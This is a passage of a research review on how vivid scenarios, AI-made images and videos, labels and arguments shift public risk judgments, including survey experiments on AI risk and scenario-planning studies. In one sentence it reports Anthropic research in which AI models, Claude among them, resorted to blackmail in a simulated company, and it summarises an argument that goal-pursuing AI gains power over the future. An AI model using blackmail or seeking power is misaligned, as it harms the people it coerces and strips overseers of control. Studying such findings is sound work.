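The researchers divided the 440 people among four photographs, so each comparison involved only about 220 people and could have missed a small change in estimated probability. They also cite an earlier study in which pictures of floods did raise the perceived risk of flooding.

Byerly Flint and colleagues then mailed each of 5,785 homeowners in Ashland, Oregon, one of the two photographs and a code for a web page about the wildfire risk to their property. Of those who received the photograph of the burning house, 18.8% visited the page, compared with 19.7% of those who received the aerial view, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Of 120 wildfire professionals the researchers surveyed, 83% expected the burning house to draw more people to such information.

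The average combined opposite effects on low-risk and high-risk homeowners. Among those whose property had the lowest possible risk score, the picture of a burning house raised visits by about 9 percentage points. The effect fell by about 2 percentage points for every 100 points on the risk scale, which ran from 0 to 1,000, and turned negative a little above 400, so the picture discouraged the homeowners with the most reason to look. The researchers suggest that owners of high-risk homes may have felt unable to do much about the danger and preferred not to think about it.

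None of these experiments gave people a probability and then tested whether a picture changed how large it seemed. *Visualizing in the Mind's Eye* (2026) uses a design that does this with simple icons. Participants learn that an imagined home has a 1%, 5% or 9% chance of wildfire damage over 30 years. They see the figure either as text, such as "5 in 100 homes", or as a grid of 100 icons with some highlighted. The icons vary in shape and colour. Participants then report how large the probability seems and how much they would pay to remove the risk. Replacing the icons with AI-made pictures of a burning home would provide the missing test of whether AI-made disaster images change how large a stated probability seems.

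### When a video looks altered

*Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments, with data collected in 2023, on how viewers judge whether a video is a genuine recording. Participants watched an actor explain how viruses work, then rated how accurate, authentic and believable the video was.

In the first experiment, which used no AI-made material, 333 people watched either the original recording or a version with a faint, drifting copy of the picture laid over it. The loss of clarity reduced average credibility from 6.2 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale, although the words were identical. A crudely made scenario video could therefore lose credibility for reasons unrelated to its content.

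In the third experiment, 365 people watched either the original video or a version with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. Credibility ratings were reliably lower only for the version with both, at 5.64 compared with 6.18 for the original, a gap of about half a standard deviation. Tests before and after viewing showed that people learned as much from the synthetic versions as from the original, so lower credibility may not stop viewers from absorbing a video's content.

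In all three experiments, people who thought the video had been altered found it less credible. The correlations were −0.25, −0.27 and −0.40, but they don't show that suspicion made the video less credible, because someone who finds a speaker unconvincing may look for signs of tampering. Even among people who saw the unaltered recording in the third experiment, 14% thought it was altered and 39% were unsure.

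The face in these videos was animated from an image of 256 by 256 pixels, which current video models far surpass. Obvious flaws were already uncommon in still images at that time. *Crafting Synthetic Realities* (Peng, Qian and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,643 photorealistic images that accounts specialising in AI pictures posted on Instagram and Twitter in 2022 and 2023. Fewer than 9% had visible flaws, and at most 1.5% carried an AI watermark. Viewers who rely on flaws will therefore miss most AI-made scenarios, but if they distrust video in general, they could doubt real recordings.

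### Views and beliefs

In August 2025, a video of a cruise ship pouring brown sludge into the sea spread on social media. Full Fact's *Video showing cruise ship spilling waste into the sea isn't real* (2025) concluded that it was almost certainly AI-made, partly because it carried a watermark from OpenAI's video generator, Sora. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) write in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, a joint report by Full Fact and the University of Westminster, that the video had more than 1.8 million views. They found "overwhelming scepticism" in the responses, where people recognised the video as AI-made, and no sign that it much influenced viewers' understanding or behaviour.

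Full Fact's original article gives a different impression, reporting that many people seemed to believe the video and quoting commenters who called it "disgusting" and wanted the ship's owners to pay "triple fines". The two accounts may describe different posts or different moments, and commenters are a small and unrepresentative share of viewers. The video is good evidence that not all of its 1.8 million views came from people who believed it, but nobody knows how many viewers did.

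Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues assessed 112 AI-related items that Full Fact had checked between January 2025 and March 2026. They judged that 24 of these were believed by too few people to cause harm. At least 22 items had a million views or more, but over half of those had little or no potential to cause specific harm. Belief also depended on what viewers already knew. Many people believed an AI-made video of Hurricane Melissa, but most of them lived outside the storm's path. Another AI-made image suggested that the Burj Khalifa was on fire, but people in Dubai could see that it was not.

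These judgments came from fact-checkers reading online responses to items they had chosen to check, not from a survey of viewers. They also concern false claims about the present, which people can compare with the news. Viewers can't check a video about the next decade this way, such as the one based on AI 2027, so its view count is an even poorer guide to what its audience believes.

### Labels and credits

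Labels reduce belief in what AI-made pictures imply, as they do with stories. In the two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labeling a post reduced belief in the claim implied by its AI-made image by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, compared with the same post without a label. In the second experiment, labels also reduced the credibility of the images themselves by 0.34 standard deviations. Labels had a smaller effect on people's intention to share the posts, reducing it by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations.

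*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that people were less likely to believe true claims when a labeled AI-made image accompanied them. They were also more likely to believe misleading claims with human-made images, perhaps because they took a missing label as a sign that the platform had found nothing wrong. A ministry that labels its AI-made picture of a plausible flood may therefore make a sound warning less believable, while a misleading film shot by a camera crew could gain credibility. In Bünzli and Eppler's third experiment, the label reduced trust in the sender by 0.60 points on a seven-point scale, about as much as unconfirmed suspicion did.

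A missing label is weak evidence that a post contains no AI-made content. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk (2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which only 61% of test uploads carrying standard markers of AI origin received a label. LeeYouk's own study tested detailed credits instead of a simple label. Fifteen viewers examined posts about a conflict between the United States and Iran, some with AI-made or AI-edited images, and could look up which tools the creator had used, for what purpose and on which parts of the picture.

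In 26 of 135 ratings, a viewer was comfortable with the disclosure but had little trust in the image's authenticity. One remarked, "If it's AI generated, I inherently trust it less." On a five-point scale, average credibility was 1.53 for a fully AI-made image, 2.33 for a partly AI-made one and 4.27 for one made without AI. These figures are rough because there were only 15 viewers, and the images also differed in content. LeeYouk argues that lower trust may be the right response, since the credits show that a picture is not a record of events.

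Viewers cannot tell whether a flood is likely just from knowing that an AI model made the picture of a flooded city. None of these experiments tested a label that gave the probability of the event shown or the number of alternative scenarios the makers had considered.

Credits also depend on who writes them. When LeeYouk asked 15 creators to describe the same fully AI-made picture of an airstrike, nine classified it as a simulated scene. The others chose labels such as "visual enhancement" and, in one case, "audio cleanup".

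## Survey experiments on the risks of AI

Most of the depictions described so far showed satellites failing, cities flooding or houses on fire. Researchers have run fewer experiments on the risks of AI itself, and nearly all of them used text. These experiments are harder to interpret because many participants were already worried about AI.

### Public concern before any experiment

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys of American adults. In every one, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one, although the wording of the questions changed the percentages a great deal. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% felt more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would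 do more harm or more good, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good.

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 38% of American respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. But the question was about concern, and someone can be very concerned about an outcome they think has a 2% chance of happening.

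High concern limits what an experiment can detect, because a person who has already chosen "very concerned" cannot choose anything higher. Concern still has some room to rise, though. The Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that 38% were more concerned than excited in 2022 and 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. The share has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Answers to a different question have shifted more recently. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% within a year in polling by Bentley University and Gallup.

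Four of the experiments below recruited volunteers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Roser left out surveys of volunteers because they can mislead badly. In one such survey, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel the same question. This is a serious problem for estimating how many people hold a view. It is less serious for an experiment, which compares volunteers with other volunteers, but the size of an effect may still differ in the wider public.

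### One victim or many

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the EA Forum, describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward on whether stories about AI risks cause more concern when they focus on one person. In the experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about a risk such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of real people), harmful chatbots or the use of AI to design chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. ChatGPT drafted the stories in June 2023, and the researchers edited them for consistency.

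Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading a story. Concern rose after every story, but the post describes no comparison group that read about something else. People who answer the same questions before and after an alarming story can guess what the researchers expect, so the increase may be partly due to participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

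Comparing the two versions is safer because both groups read something alarming. Concern ended 0.06 points higher among people who had read about one victim. The post does not give the length of the scale, but on a five-point scale the difference would be 1.5% of the distance from the lowest answer to the highest. An experiment with 1,794 people can detect a difference this small (p = 0.016) even if it has little practical importance.

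Ward and colleagues attribute most of the difference to vividness. In their statistical model, how vivid participants found the story accounted for 0.04 of the 0.06 points, and how controllable the risk seemed accounted for almost none. However, the post's text describes the stories with one victim as more vivid, while a chart caption describes them as less vivid.

The model supports the text. In the model, switching from one victim to statistics lowered concern through its effect on vividness, as expected if the statistical stories were less vivid and less vivid stories caused less concern. The caption could be right only if more vivid stories made people less concerned, which would undercut the advice in the post's title. The caption also numbers the two versions differently from the text, so its labels are probably reversed. However, participants rated the vividness themselves, and people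 alarmed by a story may call it vivid for that reason.

The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one set in a hypothetical future. The others came from news reports. An invented event can therefore cause at least as much concern as real ones, although a nerve agent is also a graver threat than a biased camera.

The extra concern about a single victim looks inflated, because that version gave readers less information about how common the harm was. But Ward and colleagues measured concern rather than judged probability, and they take no position on whether raising concern is good. They acknowledge that vividness can go too far, as it may have with nuclear power in the television series *Chernobyl*. On LessWrong, another forum where the post appeared, a reader objected that overly specific stories about AI seem to backfire. The mixed reactions to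 the 14-month wait in the As-If Machine's science-funding story offer some support for this.

### Doomsday headlines

An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Critics argue that warnings about existential risk from AI distract people from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. Participants were American in the first and third experiments, and half American and half British in the second.

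Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening paragraphs in the style of the *New York Times*, so that what each group read would differ in content but not in tone. One group read five headlines about existential threats, another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read none.

Hoes and Gilardi measured perceived risk in three ways. In the first experiment, participants rated only capability, meaning how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given problem. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they added a separate measure of each. Participants rated how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened.

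Doomsday headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. When participants in the third experiment answered on a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31, which is proportionally much smaller. That increase was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. The adjustment matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and if all of them had been false, about three or four would still have passed the usual significance threshold by chance.

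The study's clearest measure of inflated risk judgments is how likely participants thought existential harm was within ten years. The article charts each group's ratings on this question but does not estimate the headlines' effect on them. It reports only that participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, whichever headlines they had read. These lower ratings leave more room for judged likelihood to rise than the polls on worry would suggest.

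The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the doomsday headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but rated those harms 0.36 points more likely. Neither difference was significant after adjustment, and both were close to zero in the third and largest experiment. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically reduce attention to present ones.

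Under Bordalo and colleagues' memory model, a film about one AI risk could lower estimates of others. The headlines caused no reliable drop of that kind, but five headlines are far less vivid than a film, and participants answered while AI risk was fresh in their minds. Someone who has to think of the risks unprompted, weeks later, may be more likely to overlook some.

### Warning articles and word choice

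In 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues tested longer texts in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, which mainly studied language that describes AI systems as if they were people. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, they also had 100 Americans read excerpts from three published warnings, a condition they called Doomsday. One was an overview of catastrophic AI risks by the Center for AI Safety. Another was a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google and was warning about the technology's dangers. The third was Anthropic research in which AI models, including its own Claude, resorted to blackmail in a simulated company.

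After excluding three people who failed a reading test, the researchers compared answers from before and after. On five-point scales, the average rating of AI's effect on society became less positive, falling from 2.25 to 1.85. Confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Opinions on who is responsible for AI-related harm and whether AI will replace human workers barely changed.

The result for fear of losing control over AI was inconclusive. Average agreement with statements about it fell from 3.21 to 3.07, but the three articles about catastrophe are unlikely to have reassured participants, and the questions probably explain the drop. Hou and colleagues used different statements before and after to avoid repetition. The earlier ones were easy to accept, such as that AI systems can influence people's opinions. The later ones were more extreme, including that humans may no longer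 be able to turn advanced AI systems off.

The other participants answered the same questions but read neutral explanations of AI, so comparing the groups helps get around this problem. Their agreement fell by 0.29 to 0.75 points, depending on the text, compared with 0.14 in the Doomsday group. The warning articles therefore probably increased fear of losing control, and the harder questions hid the increase. The same comparison strengthens the other two findings, since people who read neutral texts became slightly more positive about AI's effect on society and more confident in safety testing. Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday group only with its own earlier answers, so they did not test these differences between the groups.

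The main experiment comes closer than any other on AI to a test of invariance. The researchers edited explanatory articles about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and about recommendation systems, which suggest products or videos, to make two versions of each with the same content. They wrote in one version that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The 718 people who read these texts changed their opinions by about the same amount whichever version they read. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference between the versions on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

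Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text matters more than its style. Their results fit this, but they varied only one feature of style, such as whether the text used "thinks" or "processes", and both versions were sober explanations. The difference between a dramatic story and a list of facts could be much larger.

### Spelling out what goes wrong

Scenarios can also concern small, everyday failures. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* gave each of 960 Americans one of 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot named Waso. Half read only how someone was using Waso, for example to find a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy. The other half also read what went wrong, in this case that Waso recommended a recipe containing nuts.

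Participants named much the same consequences whether or not the scenario spelled out the failure. For familiar uses of a chatbot, a brief description seems to be enough for people to work out what could go wrong. But participants rarely mentioned problems with how developers collect data, which happen out of sight, even in scenarios designed to illustrate them.

Most participants judged both the failures and their consequences to be likely, though they tended to rate physical harm as less likely than other kinds. When Tolsdorf and colleagues had earlier asked about risks from a general list, people considered most of them unlikely. The researchers suggest that scenarios make risks easier to relate to. If so, the difference could be a form of inflation, but it could also arise because the two studies recruited different people or because many of the Waso scenarios were based on real incidents.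 For example, every participant who read about students using Waso to write their essays rated it very likely, which is surely accurate.

The experiment did not compare a scenario with an abstract description of the same risk, and only about 20 people saw each version of each scenario. The likelihood ratings from the two halves of the sample aren't comparable, because one half rated a failure they had thought of themselves and the other half rated the one they were given.

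The scenarios made participants aware of a wider range of risks. When asked in general about the impact of generative AI, participants who saw a downside mostly mentioned lost jobs, less creativity and damage to the environment. After reading a scenario, they also mentioned financial losses, injuries and legal trouble. However, the researchers did not ask participants to reassess AI's overall risk afterwards.

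### Near and distant dates

A scenario with dates seems more concrete, and closer events should feel more relevant. Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a closer date also causes more worry. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), they surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups each read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group received no date.

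When the three dates were analyzed together, participants worried slightly more about losing their jobs to technology. Of the individual dates, only the most distant, 2060, raised worry significantly. The researchers suggest that participants may have found it more credible than claims of imminent disruption. None of the dates noticeably changed support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income.

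The university's article is less clear about the role of the date than its headline suggests. It says in one place that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, and in another that only the 2060 version had a significant effect. Both can be true, because an effect that isn't statistically significant may be nearly as large as one that is. The safest reading is that a near date worried people no more than a distant one, and perhaps less.

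If credibility is the reason, an author who sets a catastrophe two years away to make it feel urgent may lead readers to dismiss it. Doubting the 2026 date is not a reason to doubt that AI will ever replace workers. However, Menon and Zhang's texts were closer to forecasts than to scenarios, since they gave a date and a list of professions but did not describe how any job would disappear.

Messages about jobs seem to engage people more than messages about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns about existential risk have not led to lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see no connection to their own lives. When the team tested messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the strongest, according to the Centre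 for Future Generations, one of the organisations involved. The test measured how well a theme might mobilise people, which depends on more than how likely they think the harm is, since a person may consider extinction a real danger and still see no point in signing a petition.

### Arguments instead of stories

Arguments that don't depict a particular future can also change people's estimates of risk. If arguments and stories have similar effects, a higher estimate after a vivid scenario is weaker evidence that vividness caused the increase.

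Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a Harvard University event for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. He argued for 13 minutes that such AI could cause human extinction. He then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer who raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

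Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if its development went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

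| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed the most, as they did in the As-If Machine experiments, although the fall among experts came from just two people. Here too, the change could reflect either learning or inflation. Kestin and Soares also found that people, especially newcomers, became more confident in their estimates, and interpret this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. But a rise in confidence doesn't show whether they learned or inflated their estimates, since confidence also rose in the imagination experiments Koehler reviewed.

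The event had no control group, and one of the researchers had just presented the case to the audience. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to report higher estimates, even though the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if unconvinced attendees were more likely to leave early, the reported average increase is too large. The audience was also unusual. When 1,321 AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption of unimpeded development, their average estimate was 16.2% and their median 5%.

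AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, tested arguments on the general public. Its wiki page *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lays out each argument as a short series of steps. In one, people build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and make the systems capable enough to gain power, so that AI ends up controlling the future. This argument describes an AI catastrophe very plainly, with no characters, dates or places. The page then lists counterarguments, such as that AI may not tend to have harmful goals.

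AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a "small and scrappy poll" that the team ran in four rounds because the first results confused them. When people read an argument together with its counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimate of existential risk than raised it. Without the counterarguments, slightly more raised it than lowered it. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, an automated summary of the post, reports that the average increase was 1.3% and that answers also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button.

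The drop after reading both sides is hard to justify if the counterarguments were weaker than the argument. One commenter on the AI Impacts post called the drop embarrassing and suggested that the mere existence of a counterargument may count against a claim. A survey could test this by following each counterargument with a reply, though the reply might just raise the estimates again. Or the counterarguments may have been good. An objection shows readers which step might fail, and according to support theory that should lower their estimate.

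The effect of the answer format calls for caution in interpreting all the studies in this section. If a slider and a text box can produce different probabilities for the same risk, then many people have no settled estimate for a message to distort. McKenzie and colleagues make a similar argument about preferences.

People who have thought about the subject for longer seem harder to persuade. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes a project in which sceptics and people concerned about AI examined why they disagreed. The typical sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end, while the typical concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. Theoretical arguments usually failed to persuade the sceptics, who said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. A generated scenario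 is not a demonstration, so it should not persuade people who reason this way unless it points out a mechanism they had missed.

### Science fiction

Films showed machines turning on their makers long before AI could generate scenarios. These films could have raised concern about AI or made the risk seem too much like a film to take seriously. Direct experimental evidence on this is hard to find.

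The interviews reported in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* are relevant but do not settle the question. The experts complained that popular culture polarises opinion on AI and distracts the public from what the technology can currently do. One described what amounts to the availability heuristic, noting that writers on superintelligence, such as Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark, tell "wonderful stories" that make the subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk doesn't necessarily lie there. Another said Hollywood uses few plots, such as the "Pinocchio story" of Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*.

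These are opinions rather than measurements of audiences. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments cast some doubt on the idea that stories of doom distract people, but reading five headlines is very different from watching such films for decades. A survey comparing science-fiction fans with other people would not settle the matter either, because the fans may already differ in their knowledge of technology and their attitude to it.

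The closest parallel is *The Day After Tomorrow*. After seeing it, cinema-goers in Norwich were more concerned about climate change but thought extreme events less likely. A film about a robot uprising could similarly make people more worried about AI but also make them doubt that it could ever escape human control. In *Terminator*-like stories, the machines are conscious, hostile and armed, whereas the argument for AI risk on the AI Impacts wiki requires only that they be capable and have the wrong goals. People who judge the argument by these stories may reject it because the stories are implausible.

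### No experiment with video

The table lists what each team measured. Every measurement of an effect came from the same session or event as the message.

| Study | What people received | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues | Stories drafted by AI, about one victim or with statistics | Concern about AI risks | Rose after every story, and by 0.06 points more with one victim |
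| Hoes and Gilardi | Doomsday headlines rewritten by AI | AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | Up 0.28 and 0.25 points compared with no headlines |
| Hou and colleagues | Excerpts from published warnings | AI's effect on society, five-point scale | 0.40 points less positive than before |
| *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* | Everyday scenarios, with or without the failure | Consequences named | Much the same in both versions |
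| Menon and Zhang | Text with a date for job-threatening AI | Worry about losing one's job | Significant increase only for 2060 |
| Kestin and Soares | Talk, conversation and questions | Probability of extinction or disempowerment | Up 6 percentage points, no control group |
| AI Impacts | Written arguments | Probability of existential risk | Up slightly, but down with counterarguments |

None of these studies followed up with participants days or weeks later, so the results do not show whether the changes lasted. Only the last two asked about the probability of an AI catastrophe and reported how much the answers changed, and both tested arguments rather than stories. For stories about AI, the published effects are on concern and on a capability question that mixes likelihood with impact.

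None of the teams used video, and no experiment appears to have tested an AI-made video of an AI catastrophe. Results for headlines and short stories are a poor guide to the effects of such a video, because "may" and "could" are hard to convey on film. Results for AI-made pictures of car-free streets and climate disasters conflict, so even the direction of a video's effect is uncertain.

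## Experiments with scenario planning and forecasting

Headlines and films usually show people one future. In scenario planning, managers or officials test a plan against several contrasting futures rather than trying to predict what will happen. Advocates say this makes people less sure of any single future. If so, an organisation could guard against the influence of one vivid AI-generated scenario by generating others that contrast with it.

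### Several futures for one plan

Scenario planners often create futures by combining two major uncertainties. A payments company might ask whether attacks on satellites will become common and whether people will still carry cash, which gives four combinations. The planners write a story for each and ask how the company's plans would fare. A plan is robust if it is useful in most of the four futures and wasteful in none. If a plan is useful in some and wasteful in others, the company might delay it or build it in stages.

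Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, trace scenario planning to government agencies in the United States and France in the 1950s. Shell adopted it in the late 1960s, and the company's response to the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973 made the method famous. By 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies reported using it.

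The evidence that scenario planning improves decisions is thin for such a popular method. One study linked it to faster growth and higher profits, but successful companies may be more likely to adopt it. Phadnis and colleagues searched for experiments on whether it changes managers' judgment and found three, all with students.

### Confidence after several scenarios

When overconfident people give a range that they are 90% sure contains next year's sales, the range is often so narrow that the true figure falls outside it. In *Multiple scenario development* (1993), Schoemaker argued that scenario planning counteracts this overconfidence by using the conjunction fallacy, which makes detailed stories seem more likely than they should. A manager who expects sales of 90 to 110 units may start to take 150 seriously after working through a convincing story that ends there. In Schoemaker's experiments,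 MBA students gave wider ranges for figures such as profit margins and market share after using scenarios.

On this account, scenario planning works by inflating the judged probability of unusual outcomes, just as a frightening film might. That helps people whose ranges were too narrow, but it would make a range that was already about right too wide.

Two other experiments found that scenarios made people more confident. Schnaars and Topol (1987) asked people to forecast from past figures and gave some of them an optimistic, a pessimistic and a middle scenario as well. Those who received the scenarios were more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate, according to Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, had 186 people read one scenario,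 two scenarios or none before forecasting a quantity, such as world population, over the next 50 years. Reading any scenario raised confidence, and people who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than people who read one.

These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Schoemaker measured the width of people's ranges, while Kuhn and Sniezek distinguish uncertainty about the possible values from confidence in a particular forecast. Someone can give a wide range for world population and still feel surer of their best guess because they now have a story to support it. In Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment, the number and type of scenarios did affect uncertainty. For planning, the range matters more than confidence because it determines which outcomes a plan has to cope with.

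Phadnis and colleagues suggest two further explanations. Schoemaker had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges even without scenarios. The students also forecast figures related to problems they had chosen themselves, whereas few of Kuhn and Sniezek's participants would have known much about population trends.

### Scenarios people receive and scenarios they write

Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) also noticed, in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, that researchers who found higher confidence had given participants finished scenarios, while those who found lower confidence had asked participants to write their own. People may find their own scenarios more plausible and more relevant to their concerns. If so, managers would become more confident after reading finished scenarios from a language model and less confident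 after writing their own. Systems such as the As-If Machine, in which people write with an AI model, would have an effect somewhere in between.

The table compares the three experiments with two later ones.

| Study | Who wrote the scenarios | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnaars and Topol | Researchers | Confidence in forecasts | Rose |
| Schoemaker | Participants | Width of ranges | Widened |
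| Kuhn and Sniezek | Researchers | Confidence in forecasts | Rose |
| Goodwin and colleagues | Researchers | Confidence that sales would be close to the forecast | No reliable change |
| Phadnis and colleagues | Researchers | Confidence in investment advice | No change on average |

In the two later experiments, people received finished scenarios and did not become more confident, which weakens the explanation. It remains plausible but unproven, because none of the five experiments tested it directly by randomly assigning some people to receive scenarios and others to write them.

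Newby-Clark and colleagues' experiments suggest that people can ignore even scenarios they wrote themselves. In the first, 78 students chose an assignment due within three weeks and wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic scenario for finishing it. Those who wrote worst-case scenarios said they would finish an average of 0.74 days after the deadline if the scenario came true. But they predicted that they would actually finish 1.37 days before it, about the same as those who wrote best-case scenarios (1.51 days) or realistic ones (1.06). On average, students across the three groups finished just before the deadline.

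In another experiment, students who wrote both a best case and a worst case made much the same predictions as students who wrote nothing. Their worst case would have been a more accurate prediction. It implied finishing 0.38 days before the deadline, while the best case implied finishing 3.04 days before it. On average, the students finished 0.70 days before it.

The students found their worst cases less plausible than their best cases, which might explain why they ignored the worst cases. But in an experiment on tax returns, plausible pessimistic scenarios influenced people's predictions of their own completion times no more than implausible ones. People took pessimistic scenarios into account when predicting how long someone else would take. Newby-Clark and colleagues conclude that people disregard bad outcomes when predicting for themselves partly because they want their plans to succeed.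 If this applies beyond essays and tax returns, engineers may dismiss a pessimistic scenario about their own AI system that an outside reviewer would take seriously.

Goodwin and colleagues cite this research as evidence that writing one's own scenarios makes them more plausible and reduces overconfidence. That overstates the findings, because the experiments measured predicted finishing times, and the pessimistic scenarios did not change those predictions.

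### Best cases and worst cases

Goodwin and colleagues tested whether scenarios help people who also have data. They gave 68 business students at Bilkent University in Turkey 20 weeks of sales figures for each of six phones and tablets. The students forecast the next week's demand, estimated how likely actual demand was to be within 5% of their forecast, and decided how many units to make. The researchers had generated the figures by adding random variation to a constant average of 125 units, so 125 was always the best forecast.

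One group received only the figures. A second group also read two mildly worded scenarios for each product, one optimistic and one pessimistic, and a third group read strongly worded versions. For one phone, the optimistic scenario described good reviews and the pessimistic scenario described a dispute with a supplier.

Students without scenarios missed the correct forecast by an average of 16.9 units. The average error was roughly 40% larger with scenarios, at 24.3 units for mild ones and 23.4 for strong ones. Forecasting software that used only the sales figures missed by 10.7. Students with scenarios also made worse production decisions. With a total capacity of 750 units, their plans would have led to average sales of 628 units with mild scenarios and 643 with strong ones, compared with 665 for students without scenarios.

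The scenarios did not reduce overconfidence either. Even a student who knew that the true average was 125 should have given only a 38% chance of being within 5% for the steadier products, and a 20% chance for the more erratic ones. Nearly all of the students' answers implied that demand varied less than it did, whether or not they had read scenarios. *Judgmental adjustments and scenario use* (Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin, 2020), a set of conference slides, lists reduced overconfidence among the findings of this experiment, which contradicts the published article.

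The scenarios seem to have done harm by making students read too much into the latest figure. In the researchers' statistical model, if the last weekly figure for the steadier products was 10 units above average, students without scenarios forecast about 8 units too many and those with scenarios about 16 too many. Students apparently took a recent rise as support for the optimistic scenario and a recent fall as support for the pessimistic one, and discounted the other scenario.

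That would be sensible if the scenarios described real developments. Someone who knows about a supplier dispute has good reason to treat a drop in sales as its first effect. In this experiment the scenarios had no connection to the figures, so students who took them seriously did worse. AI-generated scenarios carry the same risk, because a language model can write a convincing explanation for either a rise or a fall without any information about it. The students did not notice the harm, and on a five-point scale they rated the scenarios' usefulness for forecasting at 4.4 for the mild versions and 4.3 for the strong ones.

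The same three researchers and two colleagues ran two more experiments for *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019). Participants forecast product demand or a stock market index, assuming that a given scenario would come true. Those who had also seen the opposite scenario gave higher forecasts for the best case and lower forecasts for the worst case. They were also more confident in their forecasts.

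This violates invariance, since what would happen in a best case does not depend on whether someone has also described a worst case. But a single scenario can be vague about how good "best" is, and the opposite scenario may help people understand what the researchers meant. The contrast could also be useful, because a planner who treats the two forecasts as the ends of a range would get a wider range from more extreme forecasts, which would partly correct overconfidence. However, the planner could not tell whether the wider range was closer to the truth.

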